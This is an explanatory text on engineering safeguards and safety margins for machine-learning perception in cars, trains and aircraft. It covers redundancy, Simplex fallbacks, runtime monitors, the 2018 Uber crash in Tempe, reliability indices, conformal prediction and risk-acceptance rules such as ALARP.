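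In a *common-cause failure*, several channels fail for the same reason. Low sun can dazzle two cameras at once. Two networks trained on the same photographs may both miss a person in a wheelchair, even if different companies built them. Running a second copy of the same network on the same camera does not protect against learned errors, because both copies share them.

Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, recommend using at least three channels that either take different kinds of input or come from different teams using different models and training data. They cite an ISO 26262 principle that a combination of three or more independent faults needs no further safety measures, and suggest that it could also apply to learned components.

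If each of three channels fails on 1 input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a billion inputs. But if 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that affects all three, they fail together about once in 100,000 inputs, or 10,000 times as often. Morikawa and Matsubara require independence, but it is very hard to demonstrate for networks that learn from similar scenes. Testers would need to know how often the channels fail on the same inputs, and such failures may be too rare to count.

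### Letting the model decline

With a *reject option*, the model returns no answer when its confidence is low, and usually a person decides instead. Suppose a model reads 1,000 chest scans and gets 40 wrong. The hospital sends the 100 scans with the lowest confidence to a radiologist. If these include 30 of the 40 errors, the model gets only 10 of the remaining 900 scans wrong, and its error rate falls from 4 per cent to 1.1 per cent.

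The model made the 10 remaining errors with high confidence, so asking the radiologist to check a few more of the least certain scans may not catch them. Mohseni and colleagues note that a deep network's output probabilities don't fully represent its uncertainty and can't guarantee that a monitor will predict the network's failures.

Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that a classifier's confidence is most misleading where there are no training examples. A classifier usually reports low confidence near the boundary between two categories. This makes sense where the training data are dense, because cases near the boundary really are hard to tell apart. Where no data fix the boundary's position, the distance from it means very little. They therefore recommend that a person always examine cases with rare combinations of inputs. Their IBM data included an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years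 without a promotion and resembled nobody else, and the team had such cases inspected by hand.

Recognising that an input is rare is also difficult. As the National Academies explain, a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If every pedestrian in the training data was upright, the network may not represent posture, and a person lying in the road may not register as unusual. Developers can test whether a detector flags unfamiliar objects using examples they held back, but before release they can't check whether those examples resemble the unfamiliar objects that cars will encounter.

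A car that has to decide within milliseconds also has no time to consult a person. Varshney and Alemzadeh think only options like the train's automatic brake are suitable then. The National Academies suggest a milder response when the car can't identify an object from 100 metres away. The car can slow down as it approaches, which gives it a better view and more time to stop.

### How the Simplex architecture works

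The *Simplex architecture* pairs a component that nobody can verify with a simple fallback that engineers can. The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered it for control systems. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, whose co-authors include Sha, set out its logic, which has four parts:

1. An unverified controller, which may contain learned models, does the normal work.
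2. A verified fallback performs a simple action, such as braking, whose effect engineers can prove.
3. The safe region is the set of situations from which the fallback can keep the system safe. The fallback must also keep the system inside this region at every later step.
4. A switching rule checks each action that the controller proposes. If the action would keep the system inside the safe region, the system carries it out. Otherwise, the fallback takes over.

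Suppose a car travels at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared, so it needs 18.75 metres to stop. A safety computer checks the distance every half second, and the car covers 7.5 metres between checks.

When the car is 30 metres away, it can safely continue, because at the next check it will be 22.5 metres away and still able to stop. At 22.5 metres it has to brake, because at the next check it would be only 15 metres away and would collide at about 24 kilometres an hour even under full braking. The rule must therefore switch while the car still appears to have 3.75 metres to spare. If the sensors or brakes have a delay, it must switch even earlier.

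The distance at which the safety computer can reliably detect an obstacle also limits the car's speed. An earlier design for cars, Perception Simplex, uses lidar and a conventional program that groups the measured points into objects. Its developers proved that the program detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program. An obstacle has to be taller to be detectable from further away. If the lidar can guarantee detection only within 40 metres, the car in the example must stay below about 69 kilometres an hour to stop in time, allowing half a second for the next check.

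Simplex is attractive because its guarantee depends on the sensors, the brakes and the engineers' description of the safe region, not on the accuracy of the learned model. If the model missed every obstacle in the car's path, the car would keep making emergency stops, but it would not hit anything the safety computer could handle. Morikawa and Matsubara explain that, under functional safety standards, developers can treat the learned component as not safety-related if its monitor is sufficiently independent, but they must develop the monitor to the integrity level that the component would have needed.

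### What Synergistic Simplex changes

Perception Simplex can only override the controller by stopping the car, and it can't determine which lane an obstacle is in. It may therefore stop for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues reduce these unnecessary stops by letting the learned and verified parts exchange information.

First, the safety computer can use the learned model's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores obstacles further away. Safety designers usually don't let a verified part use learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues allow it only if the output and the obstacle detector don't depend on each other. They rule out using an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because a single error there could cause errors in both the detector and the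 safety computer.

Second, when the safety computer rejects an action, it can send its constraints back to the planner and request another plan. It stops the car only if the new plan is unsafe too.

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane estimates in a driving simulator, running each combination of design and obstacle position 10 times. They made the learned driver miss a stationary obstacle in every run.

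| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions per run | Obstacle in the next lane: share of runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Perception Simplex | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane estimates | 0.0 | 0.7 |

Both safeguarded designs prevented every collision, but neither finished the route when an obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended once the car stopped. Bansal and colleagues tested the feedback to the planner separately in another simulator. There, the car completed 29 of 39 runs by changing lanes early enough.

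Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, since a design that crashed in a quarter of runs would pass such a test about 6 per cent of the time. The safety claim depends on the proof. The proof assumes that the sensors work, the lane estimates are correct, and obstacles are stationary or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian who steps into the road.

The assumption about lanes is the most doubtful, because lane and obstacle estimates come from the same network and sensors. Bansal and colleagues consider the two independent because neither output feeds into the other, but glare could spoil both. They also calculate what happens when both are wrong. Suppose a wrong lane estimate alone causes an accident in 20 per cent of cases, a missed obstacle alone causes one in 50 per cent, and a wrong lane estimate misleads the safety computer half the time. When both errors occur,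 the chance of an accident is 60 per cent without a safety computer, 20 per cent with Perception Simplex and 40 per cent with Synergistic Simplex. Synergistic Simplex gives less protection here than Perception Simplex in return for fewer unnecessary stops.

### Missed failures and false alarms

Many runtime monitors check only the model's inputs and outputs and have no separate sensor, such as lidar. How much they reduce risk depends on how many of the model's failures they catch. Suppose a model fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the monitor catches 99 per cent of these failures, 1 in 100,000 inputs still leads to an undetected failure. If it catches only half, because the same inputs cause errors in both the model and the monitor, the rate is 50 in 100,000.

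Even a small overlap between the causes of component failures and monitor failures matters. In the next table, the monitor catches 99 per cent of ordinary failures but none whose cause also affects the monitor.

| Share of the model's failures that also mislead the monitor | Failures left per 100,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 51 |

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) tested a monitor for a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The monitor checks a rule that engineers wrote in a formal language: while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of images. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule 31 times. The monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5 per cent, but with so few failures, its true detection rate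 could be as low as about 79 per cent. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs.

The monitor's success is less impressive than it sounds, because Yang and Wang used the same rule to define a failure and to program the monitor. In both failures it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor relied on the detector's labels, so its pedestrian rule didn't apply.

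Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. Testers can check this rule in a simulator, where they know what every object is. On the road, the monitor would need another source of information, such as a second sensor, to tell that an object labeled a statue was really a person.

False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose the monitor also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the inputs that the model gets right. Out of 100,000 inputs, the model gets 100 wrong and the monitor catches 99 of them, but it raises 999 false alarms. About 10 of every 11 alarms are then false. If every alarm made the car brake hard, the monitor could cause more crashes than it prevented.

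Designers can make false alarms less disruptive by choosing a milder response. Yang and Wang distinguish between stopping the system, switching to a backup that keeps it running, and continuing with reduced performance, for example at a lower speed. Designers can also make the monitor less sensitive or delay its response, but then it may act too late in a real emergency.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

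| Seconds before impact | Speed, km/h | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 71 | Radar detects the woman; the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 72 | Lidar detects her; the class changes to "other" and the software predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 72 | The class alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 72 | The class changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 70 | The class changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around her |
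| 1.2 | 70 | The class changes to "bicycle", fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 65 | Suppression ends; an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 63 | The operator starts to steer |

The sensors detected the woman early enough. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't infer that she was walking across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

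The NTSB criticized Uber for doing too little to contain mistakes of this kind, which are to be expected in an experimental system. Uber had introduced the one-second suppression because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the danger or the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the suppression had begun.

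Uber had also limited braking to 7 metres per second squared. If that wasn't enough to prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. At Uber's limit, it needed about 27 metres to stop. Tempe police found that the car could average about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Immediate full braking might therefore just have prevented the collision, and would at least have made the impact much slower. In terms of the Simplex architecture, the car had already left the safe region when the software recognised the emergency, and the suppression then delayed its response by another second.

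The Volvo came with an emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but Uber's system switched this brake off whenever the system was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its brake would have prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. After the crash, Uber made the Volvo system available during automated driving, which suggests that the incompatibility could have been solved earlier.

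That left the operator as the main safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for not guarding against *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop paying attention to a system that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. A camera recorded her throughout, but Uber rarely checked such recordings. According to Fortune (2019), the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one less than five months before the crash.

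Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. Most of those drives probably never tested the safeguards, so they could not show that the safeguards would work in an emergency. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time, and allowed hard braking even when a collision was unavoidable. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when the software reclassifies it. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking for the woman more than four seconds before the original impact. The engineers knew what had happened when they made these changes, so the claim is weak evidence of how the car would handle a different emergency.

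## Margins for the risk that remains

After Uber's changes, its car could still have detected someone too late, as any car with an imperfect detector can. Once designers have removed or contained the risks they can, they leave a margin for the rest, such as more braking distance than the car normally needs. To choose the size of the margin, they need to know how much the detector's performance varies.

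### Factors, margins and the reliability index

A *safety factor* is a ratio, such as the greatest load a beam can bear divided by the load it was designed for. A *safety margin*, in the strict sense, is the difference between the two. Hansson's example of a margin is the minimum distance kept between aircraft. Engineers may need a separate factor for each kind of failure, such as one for permanent bending and another for metal fatigue.

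In an invented example, a car stops in 30 metres on average, and its camera detects pedestrians at 45 metres on average. The safety factor is 45/30, or 1.5, and the mean margin is 15 metres. Neither number measures how often the car would stop too late, which also depends on how much the two distances vary. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 metres for the stopping distance and 4 metres for the detection distance. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of the margin is √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47 metres.

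The *reliability index*, β, is the mean margin divided by its standard deviation:

β = (45 − 30) / √(4² + 2²) = 3.35

If the margin follows a normal curve, the probability of failure is the area under the curve more than β standard deviations below the mean. For a β of 3.35, that probability is about 4 in 10,000. Reducing it to 1 in a million requires a β of 4.75, which means a mean margin of about 21.3 metres.

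| Mean margin | Standard deviation of detection distance | β | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 4 m | 3.35 | 4 in 10,000 |
| 21.3 m | 4 m | 4.75 | 1 in a million |
| 21.3 m | 6 m | 3.36 | 4 in 10,000 |

In the last row, the engineers have added 6.3 metres of margin, but the detection distance varies more than they thought. The failure probability is back at 4 in 10,000, about 400 times what they calculated.

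Engineers can easily underestimate the standard deviation of the detection distance. If they measured only 20 approaches and found a standard deviation of 4 metres, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value would extend up to 5.8 metres. With 200 approaches it would extend up to 4.4 metres, and the failure probability could still be 6 in a million.

The shape of the curve can matter even more. Suppose the camera behaves as expected on 999 approaches out of 1,000 but detects the person only at 10 metres on the other one. This raises the standard deviation of the detection distance only from 4 to 4.2 metres. The formula then gives a failure probability of about 3 in a million, but the car actually fails once in 1,000 approaches. Hansson describes a similar problem with materials, where test data often can't show which of two standard curves describes a material's strength. The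 curves differ little near the average but very much at the extremes, where failures occur. Hansson considers this a major reason why engineers often use safety factors even for variations they would, in theory, prefer to treat as probabilities.

### Margin divided by uncertainty

American nuclear weapons laboratories faced a harder version of this problem in the late 1990s. Test bans prevented them from exploding a weapon to see whether it still worked, so they relied on simulations and tests of parts. They developed *quantification of margins and uncertainties* (QMU), which divides the margin M by the total uncertainty U. U includes natural variation, errors in the simulation, and doubt about where the point of failure lies. At a ratio of 1, the uncertainty could use up the whole margin. Published values for an acceptable M/U in weapons decisions range from 2 to 10.

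In the braking illustration, M is 15 metres. If the engineers count two standard deviations of variation as uncertainty, U is 8.9 metres and M/U is 1.7. If the distances came from a simulator and the engineers allow another 3 metres for its errors, U rises to 11.9 metres and M/U falls to 1.3, even though the car has not changed. They could include the 3 metres in β only by treating the simulator's error as a random quantity with a standard deviation.

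There is no standard way to calculate U, so ratios from different teams may not be comparable. U also covers only the doubts that someone thought to include, but decision-makers may see a ratio of 3 and assume that nothing has been left out.

### Training for the worst case

Developers can also build a reserve into the model during training. Instead of the average loss, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest minimising the worst result over a set of possible conditions. They use θ for whatever the developers don't know, such as the weather in which people will use the model. R(h, θ) is the risk of model h under θ, and R*(θ) is the lowest risk that any model could achieve if the developers knew θ. Training then looks for the model with the smallest value of one of these expressions:

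max over θ of R(h, θ) / R*(θ)

max over θ of (R(h, θ) − R*(θ))

The ratio corresponds to a safety factor and the difference to a safety margin. The two can rank models differently, as these invented miss rates show.

| | Clear weather | Fog | Worst ratio | Worst difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best achievable | 1% | 20% | | |
| Model A | 1% | 40% | 2 | 20 points |
| Model B | 3% | 24% | 3 | 4 points |

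The ratio favours model A, because model B misses three times as many people in clear weather as it needs to. The difference favours model B, because model A misses an extra 20 people out of every 100 in fog. For a pedestrian detector, the difference seems the better choice, since it measures how many more people are missed. However, if 95 per cent of pedestrians appear in clear weather, model B misses about 4 per cent of all pedestrians and model A 3 per cent. Developers who choose model B accept more misses overall to protect against a foggier year than they expect.

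Both expressions protect only against the conditions in the set. If the developers left out snow, the model has no reserve for it.

Varshney and Alemzadeh also describe a safety factor that limits the risk of harm for a protected group to at most 5/4 of the risk for everyone else, a threshold taken from American rules on discrimination. Developers could apply the same rule to types of pedestrian. SMIRK would have failed this test, because with its monitor on it missed the construction worker about 30 times as often as the businesswoman.

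### A certified radius around an image

*Randomised smoothing* gives an image classifier a margin against small changes to its input. The software makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and returns the answer that the classifier gives most often. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of the noisy copies, more than half, produce the answer "pedestrian". The answer then stays the same for every change to the image smaller than

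r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and changing the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" is flat and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. Most copies are still classified as "pedestrian" until the centre of the cloud reaches the boundary, at a distance r from the original image.

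The formula has the same form as the reliability index, with a margin equal to a standard deviation times a number read from the normal curve. Here the developers add the noise themselves, so they know its spread and shape exactly and have to estimate only p. If 100,000 noisy copies all produce the same answer, they can be 99.9 per cent confident that r is at least 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise that bound only to about 4.35σ. Adding more noise increases r faster than adding copies does, but it also makes the pedestrian harder to recognise.

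The radius is small compared with ordinary changes in a road scene. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ at 0.25 and p at 99 per cent, r is 0.58. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 values, so a change of that size, spread evenly, would alter each value by only 0.15 per cent of its range. Like a solver's proof, the certificate doesn't cover the change in the image when a pedestrian takes one step, and the certified answer may be wrong.

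### Shifted thresholds

A detector usually gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score and reports only those above a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold so that the car also reacts to doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 test images each contain one pedestrian. The detector scores 970 of the pedestrians above 0.5 and 20 between 0.3 and 0.5, and produces nothing for the other 10. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the misses from 30 to 10 but also produces more false detections. Lowering it further would not reduce the misses, because the remaining 10 pedestrians have no score.

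This margin therefore works for pedestrians the model detects with low confidence, but not for those it misses. It is least reliable for unusual inputs, where confidence scores are a poor guide to whether the model is correct.

### How conformal prediction sets a margin

The braking illustration assumed a normal curve. *Conformal prediction* sets a margin from measured errors and assumes no particular curve. Developers can add it to a finished model without retraining. For a detector that draws a box around each pedestrian, it works like this:

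1. Collect n calibration cases that played no part in training, and measure how far the box would have to grow in each case to contain the whole person.
2. Choose the permitted miss rate α, such as 10 per cent.
3. Sort the n measurements and take number k from the smallest upwards, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Enlarge every future box by that amount.

With 99 calibration cases and α at 10 per cent, k is 90. If the next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it is larger than the 90th smallest calibration error is therefore at most 10 per cent.

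Since k can't be larger than n, the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration cases. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases, and with exactly 999, the margin is the largest error among them. A miss rate of 1 in a million requires at least 999,999. The reliability index gave a probability of 1 in a million from two standard deviations only because it assumed a normal distribution for all the extreme cases that nobody had measured.

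The earlier formula for failure-free tests requires about 3,000 cases to show 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. The conformal guarantee needs only 999 because it is an average over all the calibration sets that the developers might have collected. They have only one, and it may by chance contain few large errors. With 999 cases, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true miss rate is above 1 in 1,000, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 3 in 1,000.

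The guarantee also covers only the average failure rate across conditions. Suppose 95 per cent of pedestrians appear in clear weather, where the enlarged boxes fail to contain 7 per cent of them, and 5 per cent appear in fog, where the boxes fail to contain 67 per cent. The overall failure rate is 10 per cent, so the guarantee holds despite the high rate in fog. Developers can calibrate separately for fog, but they then need enough foggy cases, and the car needs a reliable way to recognise fog.

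### Railway signals

*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on railway signals. Train drivers on secondary lines have to read signals beside the track, and a camera system could help them. The French team took 1,395 images from videos of 25 lines and marked the signals by hand. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 to calculate the margin and 395 to test it. They wanted the box to contain the whole signal in at least 90 per cent of detections.

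Before the correction, the box contained the whole signal in 10.6 per cent of detections. A margin of a fixed number of pixels raised this to 92.1 per cent, and a margin proportional to the box's size raised it to 89.4 per cent. The result for the proportional margin is slightly under the target, which is compatible with a guarantee that holds on average. The proportional margin added 22 per cent of the box's width on the left, 21 per cent on the right, 37 per cent of its height at the top and 21 per cent at the bottom. This made the average box about 2.26 times as large in area.

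These percentages cover only signals that the detector found. Andéol and colleagues say that this form of the method can't deal with missed signals, and that a corrected detector is only as good as the original one.

*Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters in a larger experiment, which compared several detectors on 3,414 images from 41 lines. When the experiment counted only signals that the detectors had found, a YOLO model trained further on railway images needed the smallest margins, with boxes growing by an average factor of about 1.3. This was partly because the model reported few signals and placed them accurately. When the boxes in each image had to cover at least three quarters of all its signals, including the missed ones, the same model needed the largest margins. Its boxes grew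 by an average factor of 23 to 26, which made them useless to a train driver.

For two detectors without the extra training, no margin could reach the 10 per cent target, because in some images they hadn't drawn a box around any signal and there was nothing to enlarge.

The team could reduce the margins by relaxing the requirement. *Conformal risk control*, an extension of the method, limits an average loss instead of a yes-or-no error. Here the loss was the share of each signal's area left uncovered. Another detector, DiffusionDet, needed a factor of almost 10 to cover three quarters of the signals completely, but only about 1.6 to leave an average of at most 10 per cent of their area uncovered. Whether that is good enough depends on the next step. For example, if another model has to read the signal's colour, the lamp may be in the uncovered area.

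Two years later, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to the confidence threshold, which determines how many objects the detector reports. The extended method sets the threshold first, then the box margin and the list of possible labels for each object. For each candidate setting, the developers add up the losses on n calibration images, add the largest possible loss B for the image still to come, and divide by n + 1. They choose the least cautious setting for which the result is at most the target α. With 999 calibration images, a target of 1 per cent and a largest possible loss of 1, the losses on those images may add up to at most 9.

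This deals with signals that the detector scored just under the threshold. But the guarantee assumes that the most cautious setting reduces the loss to zero, which wasn't true of the two railway detectors that drew no box in some images.

Aviation researchers are trying similar methods for landing. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) adds conformal margins around the runways that two YOLO models detect in aerial images, and proposes a detection score that accounts for those margins. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a model that estimates the aircraft's position from points on the runway, with an uncertainty estimate for each point. A consistency check adapted from satellite navigation then rejects faulty outputs. *Unifying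 Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists conformal prediction among the methods a runtime monitor can use to discard uncertain outputs.

All these guarantees hold only if future cases resemble the calibration cases. Successive images from a moving train or aircraft depend on one another, so the railway team left at least three seconds between images in the first experiment and at least five in the second. They expect it will be difficult to adapt the guarantee to continuous video.

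### More distance or less speed

The car in the braking illustration can also gain margin by driving more slowly. If its brakes slow it at 6 metres per second squared and it reacts half a second after detecting someone, it stops in 30 metres from about 58 kilometres an hour. Slowing to about 51 kilometres an hour increases the mean margin from 15 to 21.3 metres. If the standard deviation of the detection distance is 6 metres instead of 4, the car needs a mean margin of 30 metres to reach 1 in a million, and has to slow to about 39 kilometres an hour. If better measurements of the detector showed that the standard deviation was 4 metres rather than 6, the operator could therefore run the car about 12 kilometres an hour faster.

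The engineers could also apply the conformal rule here. They would measure the detection distance on 999 approaches and choose a speed at which the car can always stop within the shortest distance measured. On average, the chance that the next detection comes too late would then be at most 1 in 1,000. If the detector missed the person completely on one of those approaches, the shortest distance would be zero and the car could not move at all. This shows that no braking distance can make up for a detector that completely misses 1 person in 1,000.

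A margin can also disappear after release. Hansson cites research showing that people whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later. An operator who installs a better camera may likewise raise the speed limit and use up the margin the camera provided.

### The dispute over safety factors

Structural engineers have argued for decades about whether to keep safety factors or replace them with calculated failure probabilities.

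*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues for replacing safety factors with failure probabilities. Load and strength both vary, so their ratio does too, and a single value such as 1.5 is only a typical value from a distribution. The article concludes that this value has no engineering significance by itself. The braking example supports this, since a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 100 billion when both standard deviations are halved and about 1 in 20 when both are doubled. The publisher's description of *Safety Factors and Reliability* (Elishakoff, 2004) also warns that safety factors can create a false feeling of security, though the book argues for combining the two approaches.

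Factors can also look arbitrary. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* describes how two American toxicologists proposed in 1954 that the acceptable daily intake of a food additive should be the lowest dose that harmed no animals, divided by 100. Regulators still use that number widely. They now often give a reasonable explanation that was developed after the number was chosen, in which one factor of 10 covers the difference between animals and people and another covers differences among people.

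Defenders reply that safety factors reflect experience. According to Galambos, an American professor of civil engineering, they evolved from structures that succeeded, structures that failed, and research into how structures behave. A factor that engineers have used in bridges for a century has passed a kind of test, even if nobody can derive it.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two approaches complement each other. They find probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging how much a safety measure helps, but in most applications the uncertainties are too great for it to produce an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable against dangers whose probability nobody can meaningfully estimate, such as a structure failing in an unknown way.

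Calculated probabilities can be arbitrary too. *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design* compares building codes that use probabilities and finds that two codes can be about equally justifiable yet imply costs of failure that differ by several orders of magnitude. It therefore calls for a standard code, so that everyone at least makes the same assumptions.

Current practice combines the two. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* gives a simplified version of the usual rule, in which engineers multiply the load by one factor, divide the strength by another, and check that the increased load does not exceed the reduced strength. These *partial factors* can allow for measurement error, errors in the theory, and the number of people who will be in or near the structure. In the braking illustration, a factor of 1.2 on the stopping distance and 1.25 on the detection distance would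 make both 36 metres, so the car would just pass. Vrouwenvelder, in *Reliability based structural design*, writes that probabilistic analysis should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty, but that engineers still use other safety concepts alongside it.

The engineers Thorburn and MacArthur object that too much attention to partial factors disguises the real risk. In their opinion, adjusting the factors mostly affects cost and how well a structure serves its users, while the greatest danger to the public is gross error in design or construction. This weakens the argument for safety factors as a guard against human error. A factor of 2 covers an engineer who underestimates a load by 30 per cent, but not one who leaves out a supporting column. Leaving people in wheelchairs out of a training set is more like omitting the column than underestimating the load.

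Reserves also have drawbacks. Hansson's entry compares them to the strength of a tree's trunk. Trees need strong trunks to survive storms, but those that put too much into strength lose light to taller, thinner neighbours. A car with large reserves may travel so slowly that passengers choose to drive themselves, which could be more dangerous.

### Failures that come without warning

Doorn and Hansson's best argument is that safety factors protect against causes of failure that nobody listed. This works for a beam because most unlisted causes either weaken it, as rust or a bad weld does, or increase its load, as an overloaded lorry does. A beam with spare strength can tolerate some weakening and some extra load, whether or not the designer anticipated the cause.

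A learned model may have no such quantity. If a detector was never trained on images of a person carrying a mattress, it may produce no box for one, and a wider box margin or a lower threshold would then change nothing. Rueß and Burton (2022) write in *Safe AI* that neural networks are usually not robust on unseen inputs, and point to attacks that fool a network by changing a single pixel.

Whether a safety factor carries over seems to depend on whether the quantity has a safe direction. Toxicologists can divide a dose by 100 because less of a poison is normally safer, even if they don't know how much safer. Similarly, if tests show that a detector works well whenever visibility is above 100 metres, and that it improves steadily as visibility increases, the operator can require 200 metres and have a safety factor of 2 on the operating domain. That margin would probably also cover some things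 nobody measured, such as a slightly dirty lens. But clothing and posture have no safe direction, so the operator can't set a comparable margin for them.

Driving more slowly still helps somewhat even when the detector fails completely. A car that hits someone at 51 kilometres an hour instead of 58 has about 24 per cent less energy, and the person has a little longer to get out of the way. Box margins, thresholds and certified radii have no effect on how hard the car hits someone it never detected.

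Designers can try to limit the model to inputs that resemble its training data by adding a monitor that rejects other inputs, so that margins calibrated on similar inputs still apply. The margins then depend on the monitor, which can make errors, as SMIRK's did.

Engineers have long relied on several barriers that fail for different reasons to protect against dangers they can't list. Hansson describes the Swedish plan for nuclear waste, which puts it in copper canisters, surrounds these with clay and buries them deep in rock. By the usual calculations, not all of these barriers are necessary, but the planners keep them because the copper might fail for a reason nobody included, and the clay would then probably still hold. In a car, a second channel such as a radar can provide the same kind of backup.

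## Deciding when the risk is low enough

Designers can nearly always add another barrier, a wider margin or another thousand test images, so someone has to decide when they can stop. Engineers and regulators use several acceptance rules for this. One compares the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. Others compare the remaining risk with the ordinary risk of dying, or with the risk from an older machine or a person doing the same job.

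### Weighing risk against cost

The rule that risk must be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP) comes from British safety law. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, the Health and Safety Executive's guide for sites where major accidents are possible, describes three regions of risk. Risk above an upper limit is unacceptable, risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable, and risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is ALARP.

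Risktec, a risk consultancy, gives the limits that hazardous industries generally use for one person's chance of being killed in a year. The upper limit is 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the lower limit is 1 in a million for both. HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because some high-risk groups already faced about that much risk, so the figure reflects what people tolerated at the time rather than what they ought to accept. HSE has also said that other industries need not use exactly the same limits as nuclear power.

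Between the limits, the designers have to weigh each possible measure. The leading case, Edwards v National Coal Board, was about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court held that the risk has to be weighed against the measures needed to remove it, and that cost counts for less as the risk grows.

Suppose a second radar for a fleet of shuttle buses costs £200,000 and would prevent an expected 0.2 deaths over its lifetime, or £1 million per death prevented. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, it has to fit the radar. If the radar would prevent only 0.01 deaths, the cost rises to £20 million per death prevented, and the operator could probably argue that this is out of proportion to the benefit. No fixed ratio of cost to benefit determines when a measure can be rejected, and HSE says the courts have given little guidance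 on what "reasonably practicable" means.

Estimating the 0.2 is the hard part for a learned component. Engineers can make a fair guess at the effect of a radar, but hardly anyone can say how many deaths another 10,000 training images would prevent. The techniques also change quickly, so the best practicable set of measures may be out of date a year after an assessor approves it.

### Comparing with other risks

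*Minimum endogenous mortality* compares the risk from a new system with the risk of dying that people face anyway. The European railway standard EN 50126 uses the age group with the lowest death rate, children and teenagers, and puts that rate at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new system may add no more than about 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule doesn't require an older system for comparison, but it ignores any risk that the new system replaces. Road traffic kills about 12 in 100,000 Americans a year. If automated cars replaced all human drivers and halved that rate, they would still kill about 6 in 100,000 a year and break the rule.

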